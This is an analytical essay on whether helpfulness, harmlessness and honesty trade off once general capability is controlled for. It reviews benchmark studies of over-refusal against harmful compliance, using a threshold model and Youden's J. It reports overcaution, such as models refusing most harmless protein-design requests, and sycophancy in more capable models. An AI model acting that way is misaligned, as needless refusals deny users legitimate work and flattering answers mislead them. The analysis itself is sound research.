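# Do helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflict once general capability is controlled for?

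## The three aims, general capability and what a conflict would mean

A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many developers try to make the model helpful, harmless and honest when they turn it into an assistant. They do this in post-training, a later phase in which people or other models typically rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts it toward the answers with better ratings. A helpful model does what a legitimate user asks, which includes not refusing harmless requests. A harmless model reliably avoids causing harm or assisting it; many benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, include this under safety. Honesty means that a model's statements match what it believes, so it differs from accuracy, which is how well the model's answers match the facts.

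Researchers often report that improving a model on one aim makes it worse on another. For instance, a model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more innocent ones. Many of these reports rely on comparing scores across models, which differ in much besides the weight their developers gave to each aim. One such difference is general capability, the broad ability that makes a model do well on many unrelated tests of knowledge and reasoning. Whether the conflict would remain among equally capable models depends a good deal on what one means by "conflict", "capability" and "equally".

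### Where the three aims come from

The three aims come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed counting an AI system as aligned with human values if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because they are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want from such a system. They describe a helpful assistant as one that attempts the task, asks for details it lacks, and redirects misguided requests, such as one to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not pretend to abilities it lacks. Because this definition of honesty includes accuracy, later researchers had to separate the two. A harmless assistant does not offend or discriminate, politely declines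 to help with dangerous acts, and ideally recognizes disguised attempts to get such help.

Askell and colleagues expected some conflict between the three aims and wrote that "the best AI behavior will involve a compromise between them". Their standard example is a person who asks for help building a bomb to use against others. Helping that person would endanger other people, so protecting them means refusing the request. The assistant could avoid an open refusal by feigning ignorance or slipping an error into the instructions, but it would then sacrifice honesty by deceiving the user.

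### Four meanings of conflict

A claim that the aims conflict may mean several things. It may mean that no single answer to a given request satisfies all of them. It may mean that a model has a frontier, a set of best achievable combinations of two aims, along which more of one means less of the other. It may mean that one aim improves and the other worsens between two checkpoints (saved copies of one model at different points in its training). Or it may mean that scores on the two aims correlate negatively across a population of models. Writers easily move from one of these claims to another, but none of them implies the next.

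Benchmark scores are averages over many requests, and tests of helpfulness usually contain different requests from tests of harmlessness. A model that refuses to help build a bomb and answers every innocent question can get full marks on both, because helpfulness concerns legitimate users and the bomber is not one. The bomb request therefore creates no trade-off frontier between the two scores. A frontier does appear when the model cannot tell apart requests that deserve different treatment. *Position* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to interpret the three aims, gives the example of a user who asks about vulnerabilities in a computer system. A defender and an attacker may type the same words, so the model gives both the same answer.

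Suppose a model does have a frontier, and its best achievable combinations include 90 points for helpfulness with 80 for harmlessness, and 80 for helpfulness with 90 for harmlessness. A checkpoint that scores 60 on both is well inside the frontier. Further training can raise both scores by 20 points without trading one for the other, so a frontier does not imply that the two scores move in opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next.

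Opposite movements within each model also do not imply a negative correlation across models. For example, three models might enter their last round of training with scores of 40, 60 and 80 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. If each loses 5 points of helpfulness and gains 5 of harmlessness, they finish at 35 and 45, 55 and 65, and 75 and 85. The correlation between the two aims across the finished models is still perfect and positive.

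In real data, a correlation across units can nearly disappear within them. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages and compares scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, with the rate at which attackers got a model to comply with harmful requests. Across the hundred combinations of model and language, the correlation was −0.47, so higher exam scores went with fewer successful attacks. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03.

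In practice, people usually reason in the opposite direction, inferring a conflict within models from a negative correlation across them, and this is no safer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, gives an example. Among seven models, those that raised fewer false alarms when judging records of harmless behaviour also tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The researchers at first interpreted this as a tradeoff, but with eighteen models the correlation was +0.02.

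*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that human ratings for safety, and for conversations in which people tried to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, correlated negatively with most capability benchmarks. More capable models may be easier to lead astray, or the safety tests may simply be poor; the paper rules out neither explanation. Each correlation rests on only four averaged scores, so the results call for caution, and they relate safety to capability rather than to helpfulness.

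### How researchers measure general capability

Any attempt to compare equally capable models needs a number for capability. The usual recipe starts from a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. The researcher standardises each column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores does not swamp the others. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models, under the condition that the squared weights add up to one. Those weights form the first principal component. Projecting a model onto it means multiplying each of its standardised scores by the matching weight and adding up:

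$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{b} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ and $s_j$ are that benchmark's mean and standard deviation, $w_j$ is its weight, and $b$ is the number of benchmarks.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this method to test how far safety benchmarks merely track capability. They used twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and several tests of commonsense reasoning. The first component captured 78.3% of the variance across 27 base models, meaning models before post-training, and 70.8% across 26 chat models. Among the chat models, Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, Llama-2 7B Chat −1.86 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat −7.56. These scores are relative to the average of the models in the table, which is set at zero,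 so a different set of models would shift every score.

The percentages mostly reflect how well the benchmarks agree with each other, so they are weaker evidence for one underlying ability than they look. If every pair among $b$ benchmarks correlates at $r$, the first component accounts for a share $(1+(b-1)r)/b$ of the variance. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks for chat models, which for twelve benchmarks gives 70%, almost exactly what they report. Either a single common ability or several abilities that developers happen to improve together would produce this agreement.

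Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got a similar result from 77 base models in 21 families, a family being one developer's line of models at different sizes. Their first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first three together explained about 97%, with the second leaning toward reasoning and the third toward programming. Their benchmarks include TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, which other researchers use to measure honesty. Controlling for their capability score would therefore also control for a little of the difference in honesty between models.

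A simpler measure averages MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is equivalent to applying the same method to two tests, because the first principal component of two positively correlated, standardised tests always weights them equally. The average is narrower, though, and the relationship between capability and safety can differ even between two tests of academic knowledge. *Safety, or Just Capability?* measured the balanced accuracy with which models told safe agent records from unsafe ones, and found that it correlated at 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA. *POLAR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents protect private information while remaining useful, uses GPQA alone because too many models lack official scores on other tests. It found that higher GPQA scores went with better privacy but had no significant positive correlation with usefulness.

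A worse problem arises when the proxy for capability actually measures one of the aims. *StereoTales* (2026) counts the harmful stereotypes in stories that models write. The median number of harmful associations was similar for small, medium and large models (34, 30 and 33), but the number correlated at +0.48 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. An Arena vote records which answer a person preferred, which is close to helpfulness, so this result could equally be read as a correlation between harm and helpfulness rather than between harm and capability. Ren and colleagues class the Arena as a test of alignment with human preferences and found that it correlated at 62.1% with their capability score, so the two are related but far from identical.

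Newer indices, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), try to measure capability more broadly by putting many benchmarks on one scale. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives ECI scores better-justified margins of uncertainty. Those margins matter because adjusting for a noisy capability score removes only part of capability's influence, and the rest can be mistaken for a relation between the aims.

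### Why training compute is a weak substitute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a good proxy for capability within a model family but a poor one across families. It involves no test questions, and a common rule estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word pieces in the training text. Ren and colleagues had compute figures for 21 of their 26 chat models. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family, the capability score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. But each family converts compute into capability at its own rate, so two models from different developers may have equal compute and very different capability. A study of many developers has to compare such pairs.

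Outsiders also often don't know how much compute was used to train a model. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Vladimir Nesov, who had published his own estimates, lowered his guess for the Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of compute to about 25,000 in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure.

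Random errors of this size would add noise to a study's results, but errors that run in one direction for one developer do more damage. If a study overstates the compute of every Claude model by a factor of two, it matches each one with rival models that had twice as much compute. The effects of any differences in Anthropic's post-training are then mixed with the effects of the compute gap.

### Confounders, colliders and mediators

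Even a perfect capability score can mislead if a study uses it wrongly. Whether to adjust for a variable depends on its causal position. A graph shows this position by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the graphs below, each variable has one value per model.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either affecting the other:

helpfulness score ← general capability → harmlessness score

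A more capable model follows instructions better and may also be better at spotting a disguised harmful request. If so, helpfulness and harmlessness scores both rise with capability, which can hide a real tradeoff between them. Comparing models of equal capability removes this effect. Capability has to affect both scores to hide a tradeoff this way, however, and on some tests its effect on one of them is hard to find. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's own capability measure but 0.09 lower on its harm average, where higher means safer. Capability is unlikely to be confounding a comparison like that one much.

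A collider is a common effect of two variables:

helpfulness score → release ← harmlessness score

Suppose a developer releases a model only if its helpfulness and harmlessness scores add up to more than some threshold. A released model with a low helpfulness score must then have a high harmlessness score. The two scores will be negatively correlated among released models even if they are unrelated among all the models the developer trained. In this case, adjusting, or studying only the released models, creates the correlation.

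A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect:

safety training → general capability → helpfulness score

If safety training makes a model less capable and therefore less helpful, a comparison at equal capability leaves out that part of safety training's effect on helpfulness.

### What holding capability fixed would involve

General capability appears in two of these graphs, once as a confounder and once as a mediator. The graphs are consistent because they refer to capability at different times. The confounder is base capability, which a model has before the post-training under study, so that training cannot have affected it. The mediator is final capability, which the model has after post-training and which the training can change.

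Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in measured capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns from rewards for its answers. That later stage teaches a model to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless, so capability and the three aims change together. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, Radar Digital reports, and scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss and scored 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that difference to reinforcement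 learning. The index values come from differing test set-ups, so a three-point gap may mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to explain that way.

In a statistical study, controlling for capability means comparing models with the same capability score, or approximating that comparison with a partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two variables after removing the part predictable from a third. As an intervention, it would mean setting a model's capability to some level while leaving everything else unchanged, which nobody can do. A developer can add parameters, add training text or extend the reinforcement learning, but each of these may change how the model handles harmful requests in a different way. Two models may therefore reach the same score in such different ways that they are comparable in very little else.

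Researchers can control for base capability by post-training copies of one base model toward different aims and comparing the results. The copies start with the same capability, size, pretraining text and developer. Their final capability can still differ, and if the more harmless copy has become worse at mathematics, and so less helpful with it, that loss counts as part of the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness.

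Some readers will also want final capability to be equal, to find out whether harmlessness reduces helpfulness other than by making the model less capable. Comparing only copies that finished with equal scores doesn't answer this narrower question, because final capability is also a collider. A heavily safety-trained copy that matches a lightly trained one must have made up for any lost capability, perhaps with better training examples, and those examples may raise helpfulness directly. For most purposes, the question about base capability seems the better one to start with because it corresponds to a choice that developers actually face.

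### Is the conflict inherent?

Researchers disagree about what kind of thing a conflict would be if a fair comparison found one, partly because they use the word "conflict" in different senses.

An appendix by Askell and colleagues makes the clearest case that conflict is inherent, although they accept only half of it. They distinguish conflicts within one person's interests from conflicts between people. The first kind, such as when telling someone a painful truth seems to set honesty against harmlessness, is superficial if being harmed is never in a person's best interest and withholding something that is in their best interest always harms them. Helpfulness and harmlessness toward that person are then the same aim, and honesty matters because people value it. A request for help with a bomb creates the second kind of conflict, because no assistant can fully serve both the bomber and the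 people nearby. Askell and colleagues think it very likely that no AI can be maximally aligned with any two different humans, and more capability does not reconcile their interests. This is a good argument that some requests create conflict, but it doesn't show how common those requests are, so it gives no reason to expect a steep frontier on any particular benchmark.

Others attribute the conflict to immature training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the follow-up to the 2021 paper, calls the earlier work "step zero" and itself "step one", and acknowledges that it only scratches the surface on honesty. After learning from human feedback, its large models already did better than plain language models on nearly all capability tests, which suggests that a loss of capability is avoidable.

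More recent evidence concerns reward models, which rate answers during post-training. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), reward models that learned both aims together did not consistently match those that learned only one, and the researchers suspect that the aims interfere with each other during joint training. This interference could be a fault that a better training method would remove, or it could reflect the frontier itself, and the comparison cannot show which. The researchers also found that on helpfulness tests built to catch answers that are only superficially good, the reward models that had learned harmlessness beat the ones that had learned helpfulness, which fits poorly with any simple tradeoff.

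Huang and colleagues take a more practical approach, accepting that the aims conflict in use and asking developers to rank them according to the setting, the user and the stage of the task. In education they would put harmlessness first, to protect learners, while in creative work they would favour helpfulness. Experts may reasonably get more help and fewer restrictions than the general public. A financial adviser's assistant might stress helpfulness while a client explores goals, and honesty about risk once money is about to move. Huang and colleagues also argue that helpfulness and harmlessness can improve together, so their proposal does not depend on the aims conflicting everywhere. It is a rule for choosing a point on the frontier, and it would be useful whether the frontier is steep or nearly flat. It also makes a single score per aim harder to interpret. If a model follows different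 priorities in a classroom and in a security firm, its harmlessness score will depend on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

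## Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A model can err by refusing a harmless request (over-refusal) or by carrying out a harmful one (harmful compliance). Several research groups have measured both error rates in the same models to see whether avoiding one mistake means making more of the other. The correlations they found range from nearly 0.9 to nearly zero. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people decide whether a faint signal is present, explains how the same mechanism can produce both results.

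### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose a model forms an impression of how harmful each request is, and refuses whenever that impression exceeds a threshold $t$. The impressions are noisy. For harmless requests they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful requests the distribution has the same shape but its mean is $d$, so $d$ measures how well the model tells the two kinds apart. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, the model refuses these shares of harmful requests ($H$) and harmless ones ($F$):

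$$H = \Phi(d - t), \qquad F = \Phi(-t)$$

With $d = 2$ and $t = 1$, the model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. If its developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, it refuses 93% and 31%. This is a tradeoff in the strict sense, because the model has become more willing to refuse without getting better at recognizing harm. With $d = 3$ and $t = 1.5$, better discrimination improves both rates at once, and the model refuses 93% of harmful requests but only 7% of harmless ones.

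Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo differ almost only in their threshold for refusing. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and about 600 toxic ones. The March 2023 version refused 57.4% of the harmless prompts and 94.7% of the toxic ones. The January 2024 version refused 12.7% and 62.1%. Solving the two equations for each version gives a $d$ of 1.43 for the first and 1.45 for the second, while $t$ rises from −0.19 to 1.14. A version released between them did slightly better, with a $d$ of 1.7. GPT-4 Turbo refused the same 12.7% of harmless prompts as the later GPT-3.5 but 96.5% of the toxic ones, so its $d$ is near 3. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because GPT-4 Turbo was one of three models whose majority vote decided which prompts counted as harmless.

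An instruction can also move the threshold without any training. When Cui and colleagues told models to be helpful and safe, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 refused about 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more harmless ones. If those figures are percentage points, $d$ stayed at about 1.4, so the model refused more without getting better at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20 points more toxic prompts and only 10 points more harmless ones, which implies that its discrimination also improved somewhat.

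### What a correlation across models reveals

The two equations also predict the results of comparing many models. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to the refusal rates gives $z_H = d - t$ and $z_F = -t$, which are easier to work with.

If all models have the same $d$ and differ only in $t$, models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, with a perfect positive correlation between the two. People usually call this pattern a tradeoff.

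If the models have the same $t$ and differ only in $d$, they refuse different shares of harmful requests but the same share of harmless ones, so the correlation is undefined. Better discrimination reverses the pattern only if the threshold rises with it. It might, because a developer who wants to keep the two errors equally rare will put the threshold halfway between the two means, at $d/2$, and will raise it as the model improves. Then $z_H = d/2$ and $z_F = -d/2$, and the correlation between them is $-1$.

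Real models presumably differ in both respects. Let $t = d/2 + c$, where $c$ is how far a developer leans toward answering, and suppose that $c$ is unrelated to $d$. If $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_d$ are the standard deviations of $c$ and $d$ across the models, the correlation between $z_H$ and $z_F$ is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_c^2 - \sigma_d^2/4}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_d^2/4}$$

The correlation between the two refusal rates is positive when leanings vary by more than half as much as discrimination, negative when they vary by less, and zero when the two effects cancel. For example, take four models, two with $d = 2$ and two with $d = 3$, and let one of each pair lean 0.25 toward answering and the other 0.25 toward refusing. The models with $d = 2$ refuse 77% and 89% of harmful requests, respectively, and 11% and 23% of harmless ones. Those with $d = 3$ refuse 89% and 96% of harmful requests, and 4% and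 11% of harmless ones. The correlation across the four models is close to zero, yet lowering the threshold of any one of them would make it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones.

A correlation across models measures how the models differ from each other, not how steep the tradeoff is within any one of them. A correlation of 0.89 implies that models' inclination to refuse varies about twice as much as their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

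### Four studies and their signs

Researchers report these correlations with different signs because some count refusals of harmful requests and others count harmful answers. The last column of the table puts them on one scale, where a positive number means models that handle harmful requests more safely also refuse harmless ones more often.

| Study | Models | Design | Published correlation | On one scale |
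|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 32 from eight families, released 2023–24 | Refusal of hard harmless prompts against refusal of toxic prompts | +0.89 (rank) | +0.89 |
| Deniz and colleagues | 20 of the 24 tested | Over-refusal against safe handling of harmful prompts, all newly generated | +0.836 (rank) | +0.84 |
| Hasan and Biswas | 21 with downloadable weights | Over-refusal against harmful answers | −0.032 (Pearson) | +0.03 |
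| Weidener and colleagues | 19 | Refusal of harmless against refusal of risky biology prompts | none | +0.88 (rank, from the published rates) |

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses newly generated prompts so that models could not have seen them in training. The harmful prompts draw on documented AI incidents and similar material, and the harmless ones use alarming language. The benchmark favours prompts on which a separate panel of models disagreed. The published correlation matches the one for 20 models, excluding the four Gemma-3 models. The correlation across all 24 is 0.77.

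Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no relation between how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they give harmful answers to toxic ones. On the OR-Bench prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave harmful answers to 29.71%. Those two models fit a tradeoff well, but Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, had high rates of both (40.70% and 11.70%). In the threshold model's terms, Llama and DeepSeek differ mainly in their leaning, and Qwen and Airavata mainly in their discrimination.

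Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate "provides essentially no information about its adversarial vulnerability". Their sample of 21 models is too small to support that conclusion. The usual 95% interval around their figure runs from about −0.4 to +0.5, which excludes the earlier study's 0.89 but is consistent with a moderate tradeoff. None of the four studies adjusts for measured capability.

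### Prompts, models and judges

The studies used different prompts, models and ways of judging the answers, and each difference could explain some of the disagreement.

Prompt difficulty explains little of the gap between the two studies. Cui and colleagues drew their hard prompts from those that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. This raises refusal rates, and they acknowledge that it may have let in some toxic or debatable prompts. That would inflate the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and refusing toxic ones, because some refusals counted as mistakes would be correct. But they also ran 20 of the models on the full set of 80,000 harmless prompts, where refusals are much rarer. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard prompts but only 9.0% of the full set. Refusal rates on the full set still have a rank correlation of about 0.88 with refusal rates on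 toxic prompts. The margins of error that Hasan and Biswas report imply that they used the full set too.

The kind of prompt matters far more. Hasan and Biswas also tested their models on XSTest, a set of matched safe and unsafe questions, and on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups. On the common scale, their published rates give a correlation of +0.31 on XSTest and −0.72 on ToxiGen. The models and the judge are the same as before, but on ToxiGen the models that refused more harmless prompts also gave more harmful answers. Airavata refused half of the harmless ToxiGen prompts and had the highest rate of harmful answers. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.43. Most of the other models gave harmful answers to well under 1% of the toxic prompts, so a few weak models account for much of this result. Even so, the threshold model predicts this reversed pattern when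 discrimination varies more than twice as much as leaning.

The choice of models also has a large effect. The 32 models in *OR-Bench* include early Claude models and the Llama-2 family, which refused nearly everything that looked dangerous. Without the five Claude and three Llama-2 models, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.77. In the other study, removing Airavata alone raises the correlation on the OR-Bench prompts from 0.03 to 0.40, and also removing the three Qwen-2.5 models raises it to 0.60. Being unusually good or bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones is not a valid reason to exclude a model, but the near-zero correlation depends heavily on these four models.

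The two studies have five models in common: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Across these models, the rank correlation is 0.9 in Cui and colleagues' results and 0.67 in Hasan and Biswas's. This suggests that the two teams would have disagreed much less if they had tested the same models, though five is a very small sample.

Automated judges add noise, mostly to the measurement of harmful compliance. Hasan and Biswas had two language models classify every answer. Across the tested models, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.11% of the toxic ToxiGen prompts according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. One of the researchers then inspected 50 of the judges' disagreements and reportedly sided with one judge in 47 cases and with the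 other in 41. These counts add up to 88, so they can't both be right if the judges disagreed in all 50 cases, and the check is little help in deciding which judge is more accurate.

Noise of this kind pulls a correlation toward zero. If agreement between judges measures their reliability, then by the standard correction the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{0.990 \times 0.356}$, or about 0.59. A true correlation of 0.89 would appear as about 0.53. Unreliable judging could therefore hide much of a tradeoff, though probably not all of it.

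The studies also count different things as a failure. Cui and colleagues recorded whether a model refused a toxic prompt, while Hasan and Biswas recorded whether its answer was harmful. A model can answer a toxic prompt harmlessly, for example by correcting its premise. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 9.0% of the toxic prompts in the first study but gave harmful answers to only 0.46% in the second. The threshold model allows only refusal or compliance, so it leaves out harmless answers to toxic prompts, which give developers a way to make models safer without more refusals. This difference in scoring cannot explain the whole disagreement, since Deniz and colleagues also gave credit for safe answers and still found a strong correlation.

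Combining several safety tests into one score can obscure the pattern further. Deniz and colleagues compared their safety ranking with that of an existing leaderboard and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.016. The leaderboard averages seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two that scan the models' output for offensive content. When they used only the seven refusal tests, the correlation was 0.670. Qwen3.5-27B came last of 14 models on the leaderboard and third on the new prompts. A study that measured harmlessness by the leaderboard's average could easily miss a tradeoff that would show up in the refusal tests alone.

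These comparisons suggest that results disagree mainly because the mix of prompts and models differs, and less because judging is unreliable. The high correlations are real, but they come from sets of models whose developers chose very different thresholds for refusal.

### Do larger models discriminate better?

If more capable models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, larger models in a family should refuse fewer harmless requests and answer fewer harmful ones, and some do. On the OR-Bench prompts, Hasan and Biswas found that moving from the 7-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 cut over-refusal from 0.26% to 0.13% and harmful answers from 29.71% to 15.69%. The same increase in size also reduced both in the Qwen-2.5 family.

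The Gemma-3 results are harder to interpret. Deniz and colleagues present them as a case of larger models being less safe. They report that the 1-billion-parameter model handled 93.8% of harmful prompts safely and the 27-billion-parameter model only 85.5%. The larger model often opened with a disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full. But it also answered 99.7% of harmless prompts, against 96.3% for the smaller model. If every safe response counts as a refusal, $d$ rises from about 3.3 to 3.8 and the threshold for refusing also rises, so the larger model may be better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones but refuse less readily.

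These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The larger model refused only about two of the 684 harmless prompts, too few for a precise estimate of $d$. The researchers' comparison of two safety judges also lists Gemma-3-27B's safety rate under the main judge as 13.5% instead of 85.5%, and GPT-4o's as 42.0% instead of 68.0%.

### Why refusal rates misrank models

People often take a high refusal rate as a sign of safety. In the threshold model, however, lowering $t$ always raises the refusal rate, even for a model that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones at all. A better summary is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. It subtracts the share of harmless requests that a model refuses from the share of harmful ones:

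$$J = H - F$$

A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The three worked examples at the start of this section score 0.68, 0.62 and 0.87.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to protein design in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts that describe the same task and differ mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. They call the last group dual-use because such work can serve both defence and attack. Each of the 19 models responded to every prompt five times. The first J in the table below treats dual-use prompts as harmful and human-protein prompts as harmless. The second replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 unmistakably harmful ones.

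| Model | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | Rank by overall refusals | J, dual-use | J, unmistakably harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 1 | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 2 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 3 (tied) | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 7 | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 8 | 0.379 | 0.064 |
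| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 10 | 0.132 | 0.922 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, but it refused harmless requests almost as often as risky ones and ranked thirteenth on the first J. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusals but first by J. These exceptions are consistent with the rank correlation of about 0.88 between refusals of harmless and dual-use prompts, because even a strong correlation across 19 models allows some models to depart from the trend.

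The two versions of J also rank Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Mini in opposite orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores poorly on dual-use prompts and very well on unmistakably harmful ones, while GPT-5.4 Mini does the reverse. Weidener and colleagues kept a legitimate research context in the dual-use prompts, so it is debatable whether a model should refuse them. The J for unmistakably harmful prompts avoids that problem but is based on only 15 prompts. Neither version counts partial help as a separate outcome, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial, hedged answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts.

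J is not a pure measure of discrimination either, because it still depends on the threshold. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 of the 141 prompts changed from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none changed the other way. All but two of the 23 were harmless. A lower threshold for refusing would produce this pattern by itself, and because both versions refused every dual-use prompt, the data cannot show whether Opus 4.7 is any worse at recognizing risk. Weidener and colleagues call the change a calibration regression, and it is clearly a loss for a biologist working on human proteins, but it may not lie in the model. Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% fell under the same category of reason, which the researchers think may reflect a few standard refusal templates and possibly a filter outside the model.

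J also gives both errors equal weight, which a developer may have good reason not to do. The threshold that minimises expected cost is

$$t^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln k}{d}$$

where $k$ is the total cost of refusing every harmless request divided by the total cost of answering every harmful one. Suppose the two kinds of request are equally common and a harmful answer costs ten times as much as a needless refusal, so that $k = 0.1$. With $d = 2$, the best threshold is −0.15. The model then refuses 98% of harmful requests and 56% of harmless ones, and its J falls from 0.68 to 0.42 even though its developer has chosen well. If harmless requests are ten times as common as harmful ones, $k$ returns to 1 and the best threshold returns to the midpoint. A developer worried about pandemics and one running a customer service line can therefore set very different thresholds on the same model, and both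 can be right.

Reporting $H$ and $F$ separately avoids choosing weights, but it still assumes that all models rank requests by harmfulness in the same order. DeepSeek R1 apparently ranks them differently. Its few refusals in the biology test were concentrated on requests to write analysis scripts, including scripts for harmless proteins, and its refusals across prompts correlated negatively (−0.23 to −0.33) with those of all four Claude models. Lowering its refusal threshold might only make it refuse more scripts, with little gain in safety.

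## Honesty, factual accuracy and evasive answers

Refusals make honesty, like harmlessness, harder to measure, because a model that declines to answer has not lied. Whether more capable models appear more or less honest depends largely on how a test scores refusals and how well it separates honesty from accuracy. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found both patterns among the same chat models. Their capability score correlated at +0.81 with scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, and at −0.67 with resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

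### Tests that mostly measure knowledge

The version of TruthfulQA in *Safetywashing* has 817 multiple-choice questions and gives credit for choosing the true answer, whatever the model believes. An honest model therefore loses points when it shares a popular misconception, and learning more facts raises a model's score without making it more honest. Even among base models, the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability was 0.70.

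The direction of this relation has also changed over time. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MASK Benchmark* that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated misconceptions more often, but that still larger models reversed the trend.

The sycophancy test measures how often a model repeats the user's preferred answer. More capable models did so more often, perhaps because they are better at inferring what a user wants to hear. Sycophancy is closer to dishonesty than factual error is, but a model that repeats a user's answer is lying only if it believes something else. The test does not establish what the model believes.

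Askell and colleagues' original definition of honesty includes calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. How closely calibration tracks capability depends heavily on the formula used to measure it. Ren and colleagues found that better calibration correlated at only 0.20 with accuracy on MMLU, an academic exam, when they measured calibration error directly, but at 0.96 when they used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the outcomes.

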